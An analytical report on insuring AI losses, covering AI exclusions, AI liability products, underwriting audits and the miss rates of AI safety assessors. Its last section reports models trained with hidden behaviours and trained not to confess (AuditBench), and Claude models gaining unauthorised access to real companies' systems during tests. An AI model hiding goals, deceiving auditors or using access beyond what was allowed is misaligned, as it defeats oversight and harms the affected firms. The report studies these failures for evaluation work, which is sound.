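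This definition depends on what a system can do, so a language model that has only ever answered "pass" or "fail" would still count. A camera system that sorts good welds from bad is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether a pass mark is a "response". Big “I” distinguishes generative AI from ordinary AI that processes data and makes decisions, and on that view the camera system might fall outside the exclusion. Lyons warns that one badly calibrated vision system could pass an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

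The definition also does not distinguish between a company's own AI and a supplier's. A manufacturer that buys AI-generated safety assessments from an outside firm could lose cover just as easily as one that runs its own AI assessor.

### Berkley's broader exclusion

The American insurer W. R. Berkley has written what it calls an absolute AI exclusion for three types of insurance: directors' and officers', which covers lawsuits against a company's managers; errors-and-omissions, which covers professional mistakes; and fiduciary, which covers people who run employee benefit plans.

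*The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, quotes Berkley's exclusion, under which the insurer will not pay for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. CSIS points out that the word "alleged" could let an insurer refuse a claim as soon as a plaintiff asserts that AI was involved, however weak the assertion. Berkley's definition of AI also covers systems that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it would include the weld-sorting camera. The Hunton lawyers doubt that the brokers, claims handlers and judges who must apply this definition will understand it in the same way.

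Several clauses deal with how a company supervises AI. Berkley excludes claims about inadequate AI procedures or training, claims about the company's statements on its own assessment of AI risks, and claims arising from a demand that the company investigate or monitor those risks. Shumaker expects lawsuits over whether managers relied on automated decisions without proper human review. If shareholders sued the example developer's directors on that ground, the exclusion would remove the directors' cover whether or not they had a careful review process.

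Some insurers use wording that falls between ISO's and Berkley's. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has excluded claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI. The law firm Haynes Boone found the same phrase in a policy that excluded only the policyholder's own use of AI. Under that policy, a shop that sold a valve might keep its cover even if the valve's maker had relied on AI.

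### Wording on file and wording in use

American insurers often file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. Filing an exclusion gives the insurer the option to use it, but customers lose no coverage until the insurer adds it to their policies. Most available figures are counts of filings, so they don't show how many policies contain the exclusions.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions up to the end of July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, but an insurer that files one form in 49 states could account for 49 records. Those 2,369 records could therefore come from about fifty insurers filing one form each across the country, which roughly fits CSIS's count of more than 60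 insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026. A later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), repeats the figure of 2,369. Despite the article's title, that figure doesn't show how many policies carry the exclusion.

Regulators have rarely objected to these exclusions. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites a much lower approval rate, just over 41%, for roughly the same period from Insuraviews, a company that tracks filings. But Insuraviews also found that regulators had rejected fewer than 1%. Most of the remaining filings were presumably still pending, in which case regulators had approved nearly all those they had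 decided. Their reasons for rejecting filings included vague or missing definitions of AI, excessive breadth and conflict with new state laws on AI.

Nobody seems to know how widely insurers use the forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write them, told Carrier Management (2026) that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. AIG has filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Big "I" describes such filings as a "back-pocket tool" that an underwriter may apply only to the riskiest customers. Some exclusions are in use, however. Haynes Boone took its example from an actual policy, and the broker Gallagher says in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 has begun to appear on general liability policies.

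Insuraviews also found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a customer's main policy has reached its limit. If only the excess insurer adopts the exclusion, a developer might have AI cover for the first $10 million of a judgment and none above that.

Competition could slow the adoption of AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, expects insurers to adopt some form of exclusion quickly, but she told Carrier Management that broad ones could make an insurer's policies less attractive and that some insurers may prefer to charge extra for the risk. In Britain, some insurers have begun to cover AI losses explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* in October 2026. American insurers were still concentrating on exclusions.

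Insurers are also changing their policy wording to address AI agents, which can take actions as well as give advice. Some definitions in the Insuraviews filings name autonomous agents. After years of defining what counts as a hack, cyber insurers were revising their policies for agents in August, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026). An AI assessor that could release a product without a person's approval would also be an agent.

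### The injured passer-by

In the opening example, a technician opened a valve on an AI model's advice, and the escaping gas injured a passer-by. The developer had released the model because an AI assessor had reported that it was safe.

| Exclusion | Policy it changes | Likely effect on cover for the woman's claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Removes it |
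| CG 40 48 | General liability | None, because she suffered a physical injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products cover | Removes it |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | Directors', professional and fiduciary liability | Little, because these policies rarely cover physical injury, but it could remove cover for lawsuits by shareholders or customers over the release |

The developer would probably lose its cover even if engineers had tested the model extensively, because the model that gave the advice was itself generative AI and so is directly connected with the injury. The maintenance firm could lose its cover too, because Lathrop GPM warns that using another company's AI tool may not avoid the exclusion.

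The assessment matters much more if the product contains no AI. Suppose the technician did nothing wrong and the valve burst because of a bad weld. The manufacturer had relied on an AI assessor that read the design files and test results and reported that the valve was safe. The manufacturer's policy includes CG 40 47.

The insurer would argue that the injury arose out of generative AI because the manufacturer would not have sold the valve if the assessor had found the flaw. Shumaker warns businesses that "arising out of" is often broader than they expect, and that AI may not need to be the only cause. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage says that if a contractor uses AI only for a single estimate on a job, and that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply to the claim.

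A white paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI considers a similar case, in which an AI-generated finding from a company's workplace accident investigation contributes to a later injury. Rosanes reports that an insurer could use CG 40 47 to refuse such a claim. Haven sells an AI tool for these investigations, so it has an interest in how companies insure them, but warning that its customers may lose cover is unlikely to help it sell the tool.

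The manufacturer would reply that the weld was bad before the assessor saw it. Policyholder Pulse explains that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and have sometimes found cover where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* adds that courts read policy wording as an ordinary person would. Many people would say that the woman's injury arose out of a burst valve, even if they knew that a language model had approved the valve.

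The manufacturer could also argue that the insurer's reading would leave it with almost no cover. If AI checks every product the manufacturer sells, every injury from a product would have some connection with AI. Courts have often refused to let an exclusion eliminate the cover a policy promises. But this argument has limits, because the insurer would still have to pay if a visitor slipped on the factory stairs.

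Much of the published analysis comes from lawyers advising policyholders, so policyholders' arguments are better developed than the insurers' replies. No leading court decision had interpreted the new exclusions when McMullin spoke to Carrier Management in July 2026, and Lyons still wrote of "coming coverage fights" in December. McMullin thinks the first cases may involve directors' and professional liability.

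### Whether the AI made a difference

A court might ask whether the injury would have happened without the AI. Suppose the manufacturer's valves have 100 dangerous defects over several years. The AI assessor passes 30 of them, and the firm's engineers would have passed ten. If those ten are all among the assessor's 30, the other 20 reached customers only because of the AI. If the assessor's mistakes are independent of the engineers', the engineers would have passed about three of the 30, so about 27 reached customers only because of the AI.

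A better assessor might pass only five defects, all of which the engineers would also have missed. The AI would then not have changed any outcome, and the manufacturer would keep its cover. This reading would encourage firms to choose good assessors. It would also encourage independent human review, because an engineer's signed finding that the valve was safe would be strong evidence that the firm would have sold it without the AI. If any connection with AI is enough to exclude a claim, as many of the warnings assume, neither a better assessor nor a second review would preserve the manufacturer's cover.

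The test could work against the injured woman. If she argues that the manufacturer was careless to trust the assessor because any competent engineer would have found the flaw, she also helps the insurer show that the AI made the difference. She might do better to leave AI out of her complaint and sue over a defective valve, since manufacturers are often liable for defects even if they were careful.

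The wording of the plaintiff's complaint could also decide who pays for the manufacturer's lawyers. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* observes that cover often depends more on the kind of claim a plaintiff makes than on the technology behind it. Policyholder Pulse says that an insurer must generally defend the whole lawsuit if the policy might cover any part of it. So the insurer could have to pay the lawyers even if it later proves that it owes nothing towards the damages.

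### Exclusions as regulation

An exclusion leaves a company to bear its own AI losses, which can make a wealthy company more careful than silent cover would. Suppose the valve manufacturer can check its products in one of three ways. Without good checks, a defective valve may cause an accident that costs other people $20 million.

| Method | Yearly cost of checking | Yearly chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
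|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | $1 million | 1% | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| AI, with engineers rechecking critical parts | $500,000 | 1% | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| AI only | $100,000 | 4% | $800,000 | $900,000 |

The second method is best for society. Under silent cover with a fixed premium, the firm considers only the cost of checking, so it chooses AI alone. If an exclusion removes cover whenever the firm uses AI, a firm rich enough to pay for the accident chooses differently. Engineers cost it $1 million, with their mistakes still covered by its policy, while the second method costs $700,000 and AI alone costs $900,000. The firm chooses the second method, so the exclusion improves its decision.

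If the manufacturer's bank requires it to insure its products, it can't use AI at all and has to pay $1 million for engineers. CSIS fears this outcome when it accuses insurers of "regulating by withdrawal". A firm with only $1 million in assets and no such requirement would still choose AI alone, because that costs it $100,000 plus a 4% chance of losing $1 million, for an expected cost of $140,000. The exclusion wouldn't make it more careful, and its victims could recover at most $1 million.

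Exclusions can also apply to decisions that a company can no longer change. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the mistake behind them is older. If a manufacturer relied on an AI assessor when it sold a valve in 2024, an AI exclusion in its 2027 policy could leave it uninsured for an injury the valve causes that year. Policyholder Pulse suggests that adding an exclusion in 2026 may be evidence that earlier policies covered AI, but that helps only with injuries that happened in those earlier years.

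A company that fears losing its cover also has a reason to leave its use of AI out of its records. An engineer could copy an AI assessor's conclusions into a report and sign it, and after an accident the insurer would find only the engineer's report. A lawsuit might uncover the assessor's logs, and the company could lose its policy if it had answered falsely on its insurance application. But if the insurer didn't ask about AI, the company would have given no false answer. Hidden AI use would also make it harder for insurers to learn from claims which assessors are unreliable.

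Insurers have less reason to look for unreliable assessors once they have excluded the losses those assessors cause. British boiler insurers sometimes skipped inspections when they had only £100 at risk, and an insurer with an effective AI exclusion has nothing at risk. Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer unable to exclude a risk it doesn't understand might refuse to cover the customer at all. That would be worse for the valve manufacturer, which also needs insurance against slips and falls.

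John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, has called for a more nuanced approach. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that he thinks a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". The Insuraviews analysts expect some insurers to exclude all AI losses and others to restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and insurers can audit. The second approach would give a company a reason to disclose that it relies on an AI assessor.

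An exception to an AI exclusion would have to describe acceptable reliance precisely. Shumaker advises businesses to ask for an exception where they use AI "merely as a tool", and Jones Day suggests one for incidental use. A manufacturer that deferred completely to an AI assessor could still describe it as a tool, so neither phrase would separate careful firms from careless ones. An insurer could instead restore cover only if an engineer had examined the evidence and recorded a conclusion before seeing the assessor's. The insurer would then need a way to check that the engineer had done so.

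## The AI insurance on sale and what its underwriters check

A few insurers already cover AI's mistakes, and some of them examine the AI before they sell a policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 products and policy additions that offer affirmative cover (cover that names AI losses). One comes from HSB, a long-established boiler insurer, which began selling AI liability cover to small businesses in March 2026. None of the sellers appears to base its price on how much a customer defers to an AI assessor, but several ask about human oversight or require tests.

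### What makes a policy pay

Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure since 2018. A company that sells an AI system guarantees its customers that the system will reach an agreed level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the company owes if the system falls short. The main danger is model drift, in which a system loses accuracy as conditions change from those reflected in its training data. According to CSIS, Munich Re did its own evaluation of an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance.

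A similar guarantee would suit a firm that sells AI safety assessments, because the firm might otherwise owe nothing for a wrong verdict. Suppose the firm guarantees that its assessor will miss no more than 5% of known defects, and a laboratory tests the assessor on 200 of them every quarter. If the assessor misses 11 or more, the firm refunds its customers $2 million and the insurer reimburses the firm. Nobody has to suffer an injury or prove negligence first, so the insurer would lose money soon after the assessor got worse.

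In this example, an assessor with a true miss rate of 4% would still fail the test about 18% of the time by chance. Planting more defects would reduce that problem. A harder problem is that the laboratory can plant only the kinds of defect it knows about. Unlike a mortgage lender, which eventually learns which borrowers default, a developer may never learn which dangerous systems its assessor passed. The refund would also go to the assessor's customers, not to anyone injured by a system it had passed.

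Most of the newer products are liability policies, which pay when somebody brings a claim against the policyholder. Sellers include the young companies Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Leung and colleagues compared the public descriptions of such products with a list of 55 ways AI can cause losses.

| Product | Launched | What triggers payment | Threats it claims to cover, out of 55 |
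|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | The AI performs below a guaranteed level | 12 |
| Armilla AI Liability | April 2025 | A claim over an AI error | 30 |
| AIUC | July 2025 | A claim over an AI agent's error or failure | 44 |
| Testudo | January 2026 | A claim over the use of AI | 22 |

According to CSIS, the specialist insurer CFC instead added explicit AI cover to seven of its existing types of policy in June 2026.

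The counts in the table probably overstate the cover. If a product page named a danger such as hallucination, in which an AI invents false information, Leung and colleagues counted it as covered. They did not have most of the contracts, and they describe their totals as an upper bound.

The valve manufacturer whose AI assessor passed a bad weld would therefore need to read its contract closely. A policy might cover the assessor's error but pay only for financial losses, not for a passer-by's injuries. It might also exclude mistakes that began in a model the manufacturer bought from someone else. Trout and colleagues recommend such an exclusion for now, to limit accumulation risk.

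That exclusion would protect insurers, but it could remove much of the value of insuring an AI assessor. If the assessor runs on a bought model and misses the weld because the model hallucinated a test result, the insurer could refuse to pay, though it would have to pay if the manufacturer had given the assessor the wrong files. Trout and colleagues accept that without proper logs it is often impossible to tell a model's error from a customer's mistake in setting it up, so the two sides might end up arguing in court over the cause.

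Insurers also have to decide whether the harms from a single blind spot count as one loss or several. Suppose the manufacturer's policy pays up to $10 million per loss and $25 million in total, with a deductible of $1 million per loss. Suppose also that the assessor overlooks the same flaw in ten valves, and each valve causes $3 million of injuries.

| How the policy counts the injuries | Total harm | Insurer pays | Manufacturer pays |
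|---|---|---|---|
| One loss, because they share a cause | $30 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Ten separate losses | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million |

Courts have often struggled to decide whether related losses count as one event or several. Trout and colleagues recall that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Older tests consider whether losses happened close together in time and place, which is of little help with software. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI insurance policies should specify which connections make several losses count as one, for example by stating whether errors from the same faulty dataset do.

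### How much cover developers can buy

Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. CSIS gives the same range, $25 million to $50 million, for the whole specialist market. Trout and colleagues say that the largest business users will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage, and that today's policies are expensive and often narrow.

Cover of $25 million is a lot for a company the size of the maintenance firm in the opening example, but very little for a leading AI developer. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, thirty times AIUC's limit. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not pay for all of it.

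OpenAI had reportedly obtained about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* takes this figure from a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, and Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) notes that people disagree about the amount. If the figure is right, the cover could have paid about a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's. OpenAI was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and had discussed forming a captive insurer, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

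In the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for a catastrophic AI-related incident (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the money or the expertise to cover the harm (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Sellers also found that Anthropic has promised to pay some of other parties' losses without any upper limit, and that insuring its directors is becoming more expensive.

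These warnings are weak evidence of how much insurance Anthropic has, because companies list possible disasters in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. But the mention of expertise matters, because an insurer that can't understand a developer's safety evidence can't supervise the developer, however much money the insurer has.

Low limits also weaken an insurer's influence over the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes, or about $90 million a day. If an insurer objected to a careless release, it could threaten to withdraw $50 million of cover, which is little more than half a day's revenue. Losing cover could ruin a small firm that sells safety assessments, if its customers insist on proof of insurance.

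A large buyer can combine policies from several insurers. Six policies of $50 million each, for example, would provide $300 million in coverage. Each of the six insurers would have a reason to check the developer, but insurers that share a large risk often follow the judgment of the one that leads the negotiations, so the developer might face only one serious examination.

### Questions, audits and repeated tests

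According to CSIS, Beazley's underwriters now make cover conditional on customers answering a structured set of questions about how they manage AI. Trout and colleagues list what an underwriter should find out about an AI agent, including whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how much a human oversees it and how open-ended its task is.

They also want to know who is responsible for AI risk, what powers that person has and whether the person understands the technology. To test that understanding, they suggest asking about the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. An underwriter could similarly ask the person in charge of an AI assessor which defects it tends to miss. Somebody who could not answer would probably be relying on the assessor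 blindly.

Trout and colleagues would also like to see how often people overrule the AI. That figure is useful but easy to misread. Suppose an assessor passes 1,000 parts and a reviewer correctly rejects two of them. The reviewer caught every mistake if only those two were defective, but missed nine-tenths of them if 20 were. The override rate is the same in both cases, so an underwriter needs other evidence of how many defective parts the assessor passed.

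Customers often answer questionnaires wrongly, sometimes by accident, which is one reason to require an audit. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against AIUC-1, a standard it developed for AI agents. Trout, who works there, and his colleagues propose a process for auditing AI policyholders. An auditor first examines technical controls, such as limits on the tools an agent can use, along with company procedures and legal policies. The policyholder then has time to fix any problems before a second round, and may pay more or lose its cover if it doesn't. Testers examine the agent again about every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit every year. The standard also changes every few months as researchers find new weaknesses.

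Trout and colleagues say that some existing standards already combine certification with repeated testing and quarterly revisions. But a developer that installs a new version of its assessor the day after a quarterly test could use it for almost three months before anyone outside tests it.

AIUC both wrote the standard and sells the insurance. This arrangement has a respectable precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers founded. But AIUC, like Armilla and Testudo, is a managing general agent, a firm that chooses and prices risks on behalf of the insurers that pay the claims. Such agents usually earn commission. If most of AIUC's income came from selling policies and little of it depended on claims, AIUC would lose customers by auditing strictly, while its backers would bear most of the losses from lax audits. To reduce this problem, agents' contracts often give them a share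 of the profits. A backing insurer could also send its own auditor to check a few customers.

Trout and colleagues divide the tests into several kinds. Benchmarks put the same questions to many systems, so they are good for comparisons but less informative about one company's use of AI. Performance evaluations measure how often a system fails in its ordinary work. In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail, and the results suggest how bad a failure could be.

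Chaos testing comes closest to testing deferral, although Trout and colleagues propose it for another purpose. Engineers corrupt the output of one agent in a group to see whether the others contain the damage or spread it. An insurer could use this method to test whether customers catch planted defects, by making a customer's assessor report that a defective system is safe. The customer would need a safeguard to prevent a real release, and the test would work only if its staff did not know which assessment was false.

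Insurers may eventually get information directly from the companies that supply AI models. Trout and colleagues want suppliers to share data on which model version a customer uses, what actions its agents take and whether the checkpoints for human intervention work as planned. Insurers could use these records to detect a developer that never consulted its reviewers. The records would be less useful for detecting a reviewer who approved everything within seconds, unless they also included how long each approval took.

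### Professionals who rely on AI

A lawyer who trusts an AI system's research, or an engineer who trusts its calculations, is in much the same position as a developer who trusts an AI assessor. Insurers have long covered professionals' mistakes, so how they treat professionals' use of AI is the closest existing practice to insuring a developer's deferral to an AI assessor.

The Lloyd's Market Association represents the firms that underwrite insurance at Lloyd's of London. In *LMA report highlights impact of artificial intelligence on international E&O market* (2025), it announced a study of AI use by lawyers, accountants and architects. According to CIR Magazine's *Underwriters urged to adapt as GenAI transforms E&O exposures*, the study gives underwriters sample questions and advises them to talk regularly with customers about how those customers use AI. The study offers guidance, so it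 doesn't show how many underwriters ask the questions or whether the answers affect the price.

The association also stresses that customers must give a "fair presentation" of their risk, a legal duty under Britain's Insurance Act 2015. A business must tell the insurer what it knows, or ought to know, that would influence a careful underwriter, or at least enough to prompt further questions.

The duty could apply to deferral if, for example, an engineering firm pays £60,000 for cover and doesn't mention that an AI system now approves its routine designs without review.

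- If the firm made an honest mistake, and the insurer can prove that it would have charged £80,000, the insurer may pay only three-quarters of each claim. A £2 million claim would leave the firm £500,000 short.
- If the insurer can prove that it would have required an engineer's review, it may treat the policy as though it had contained that requirement from the start.
- If the firm hid the practice deliberately or recklessly, the insurer may cancel the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium.

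English law therefore already lets insurers penalise undisclosed deferral, even if the policy never mentions AI. But the insurer has to prove what it would have done if it had known, which would be difficult if it never asked about AI and charges everybody the same. Asking the association's questions could help an insurer later, even if it ignores the answers when it sells the policy, because a false answer would be easier to prove than a failure to volunteer information.

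Leung and colleagues report that some insurers of architects and engineers exclude AI-generated drawings, specifications and code from cover in policies from January 2026. The insurers justify the exclusions with Stanford research that found hallucination rates of 20% to 33% in some AI tools and 58% to 88% in others.

Those figures are a poor basis for an engineering exclusion. They come from research on legal and general-purpose AI, and they describe mistakes before a professional has checked the work. The insurer's risk depends on how many mistakes remain after that check. If AI makes a serious mistake in 20% of drawings and the engineer catches 99% of those mistakes, one drawing in 500 leaves the office with a serious mistake, compared with one in five if the engineer checks nothing.

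Legal work is easier to check than an AI safety assessment. In the 2023 American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Anybody could have looked them up in a legal database, so it was easy to say what the lawyers should have done. AI safety assessments have no similar database, and an independent check could take weeks. Leung and colleagues use *Mata* to show how cover can be uncertain. They say a specialist AI policy might cover such a mistake, while cover under an ordinary professional policy would depend on its wording.

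Insurance against employment discrimination claims may offer a better model for conditions on AI. According to Leung and colleagues, these insurers are demanding documented controls against bias from companies that use AI to judge job applicants. An employer can look for bias by comparing how often the system selects men and women, without knowing who would have been the best employee. An insurer can therefore ask for a figure that the employer already has the data to calculate. But nobody can calculate an AI safety assessor's miss rate from its verdicts alone, because that requires knowing which of the systems it passed were dangerous.

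It is unclear whether doctors' insurers treat reliance on AI differently from other medical decisions. In the past, some insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who followed monitoring standards that specified which equipment to use and when. A discount for using AI responsibly would need an equally clear rule, such as requiring radiologists to record their own finding before seeing the AI's.

There is less evidence that insurers charge professionals more for unchecked AI work. Francis-Pike and colleagues say that some insurers are considering basing cover and prices on how well a company controls its AI, instead of excluding AI completely. Insurers would find professionals easier to price than AI developers in one respect. An engineer who signs a drawing usually has a licence to lose and a duty to the client, whereas the employee who approves an AI model's release may have neither.

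### What underwriters know about their customers

Underwriters at Lloyd's have little data on how AI causes claims, so the Lloyd's Market Association asked for their opinions in its 2025 survey. It asked whether customers were using AI in ways that could lead to claims, how large the losses might be and whether customers were managing the risk adequately. Underwriters gave 94% of the responses, according to *LMA survey maps underwriters views of AI loss scenarios across key lines*.

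Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters thought customers were managing it adequately. They see a serious disconnect between this and a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

The comparison is suggestive, but the surveys put different questions to different groups. A company could manage a simple chatbot adequately without a mature system for governing agents. Lloyd's customers may also be more careful than the businesses Deloitte asked. A better test would be to ask underwriters about particular customers and then inspect those customers. Many underwriters would probably do badly on it, since they could not always tell whether a customer used AI at all.

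The association described specific accidents to the underwriters, including one in which AI gives a professional's clients wrong advice. According to CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*, the underwriters thought professional liability insurance was the most exposed to losses. This fits the association's decision to write guidance for the professional liability market. But their answers are forecasts, and AI agents have become much more capable since mid-2025.

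### Whether AI losses are insurable

Insurers often judge a new risk against criteria that the economist Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. These include whether losses happen by chance, how large the worst loss could be and whether the insurer knows enough about its customers. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied the criteria to generative AI and surveyed businesses about their demand for cover. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of the businesses wanted insurance designed for AI.

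According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of the nine criteria: the size of the worst possible loss, the frequency of losses, and information asymmetry, meaning customers know more about their risk than the insurer does. CSIS names the same three failures throughout but is inconsistent about the other six criteria. In its summary it says five are under strain, which would leave one that AI satisfies, but it later says all six are at risk.

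CSIS considers information asymmetry the most important failure because insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Insurers face much the same problem when a developer defers to an AI assessor, except that the developer may not know the assessor's miss rate either.

Leung and colleagues are more optimistic about particular risks. They condense Berliner's criteria into six and conclude that hallucination and model drift satisfy all of them. Information asymmetry, which CSIS considers the most important problem, is not a separate criterion among the six, so it has less weight in their assessment. They also treat the prices that several insurers quote for hallucination as evidence that pricing it is feasible, although cyber insurers were quoting prices too just before ransomware took them by surprise.

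Leung and colleagues rate hallucinations as independent losses because one company's chatbot can invent a refund policy without affecting other companies' chatbots. A mistake by one developer's private assessor could also be independent, and an insurer could treat it as an ordinary risk. But mistakes by an assessor that several developers share resemble the failure of a widely used model, which Leung and colleagues consider the only truly new problem for AI insurance. They found no product on the market that covers such a failure across many insurers' customers.

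## Experiments on the reliability of AI safety assessors

Before covering losses from a flaw that many AI assessors share, an insurer would want to know how often an assessor misses dangerous defects, how stable that miss rate is, and how often different assessors miss the same defects. Researchers have begun to measure all three, but mostly for AI assessors that examine language models, so the results are weaker evidence about assessors of valves or chemical plants.

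### How an automated audit works

AI developers audit a model before release to find out whether it deceives users, hides goals or helps criminals. An automated audit starts from seeds, which are short instructions describing situations to test. For example, a seed might describe a situation in which the model could secretly weaken a safety check. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the target model, perhaps by posing as a manager and inventing documents for the target to read. If the target behaves well, the auditor can change the situation and try again. A judge model then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour, and people read some of the transcripts to check the scores.

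Anthropic (2025) used an auditor of this kind in a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the people relying on it. Besides the audit, the company ran more than a dozen other kinds of test, and its staff spent hundreds of hours testing the models themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, again includes an automated audit, along with tests by outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, though Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

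An audit can miss a defect at any stage. Suppose the seeds cover 90% of the ways a model could be dangerous, the auditor provokes the bad behaviour in 80% of those cases, the judge flags 90% of what the auditor provokes, and the human reader recognises 90% of what the judge flags. Each stage seems fairly good on its own, but together they catch only 58% of the dangers (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### Miss rates on planted defects

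Researchers measure an auditor's miss rate by planting the defects themselves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations and being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess when asked.

They then had an AI investigator question each model. After a fixed amount of work, the investigator listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model decided whether any of them was right. The investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools, or 896 times in all.

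| What the investigator could use | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many possible beginnings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second model that writes many passages of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |

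Even with the best tool, the investigator missed 42% of the planted behaviours. Two of the extra tools worsened its performance. Sheshadri and colleagues found that investigators sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to work out what good evidence meant. An underwriter therefore shouldn't assume that a developer with more auditing tools has a better audit.

Today's best assessors would probably have lower miss rates, because the investigator in this test was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because the investigator had ten guesses and knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether the model has a hidden defect.

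Since all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the success rates don't show how often an assessor would flag a safe model. An insurer would want the test to include safe models too. Suppose two out of 100 AI systems are dangerous, and an assessor flags 58% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. It would raise about eleven alarms, and only about one would be real. Staff who saw that many false alarms might start overriding every alarm.

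False alarms have much less effect on what a pass means. In this example, a pass lowers the chance that a system is dangerous from 2% to about 0.9%. If the assessor raised false alarms on only 1% of safe systems, the figure would still be about 0.9%. A pass roughly halves the risk, which is useful but far from showing that the system is safe.

Anthropic had less evidence about its own audit methods. It had tried them in two exercises on models with planted misbehaviour, and the methods caught it both times. Anthropic called this evidence of a "reasonable ability" to detect such behaviour, but an audit that misses half of all defects would also catch two out of two a quarter of the time. An auditor would have to catch 59 defects in a row to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%.

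The audit of Opus 4 also underestimated a problem. In a brief initial check, the model usually responded well to simulated users with serious delusions, gently rebutting their beliefs. After the release, a larger investigation found that the model became less reliable if the conversation continued and the user kept insisting. Anthropic does not think this affects its conclusions about sabotage, but this kind of miss could lead to a liability claim because the person harmed would be an ordinary user.

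### A search that missed an incident

AI assessors also search records for past accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this set in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and it contained a fourth incident.

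The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A preliminary scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding all four incidents again is some evidence that the search worked, since a search that misses half of all incidents would find all four only once in sixteen attempts. But all four came from tests built by the same outside firm and may have looked alike, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of incidents. The first search failed because it overlooked a set of records, and a more intelligent judge would not have helped because it would not have seen those records either. An insurer that asks for an assessor's miss rate should therefore also ask how the developer chose the material to assess.

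### How stable the miss rate is

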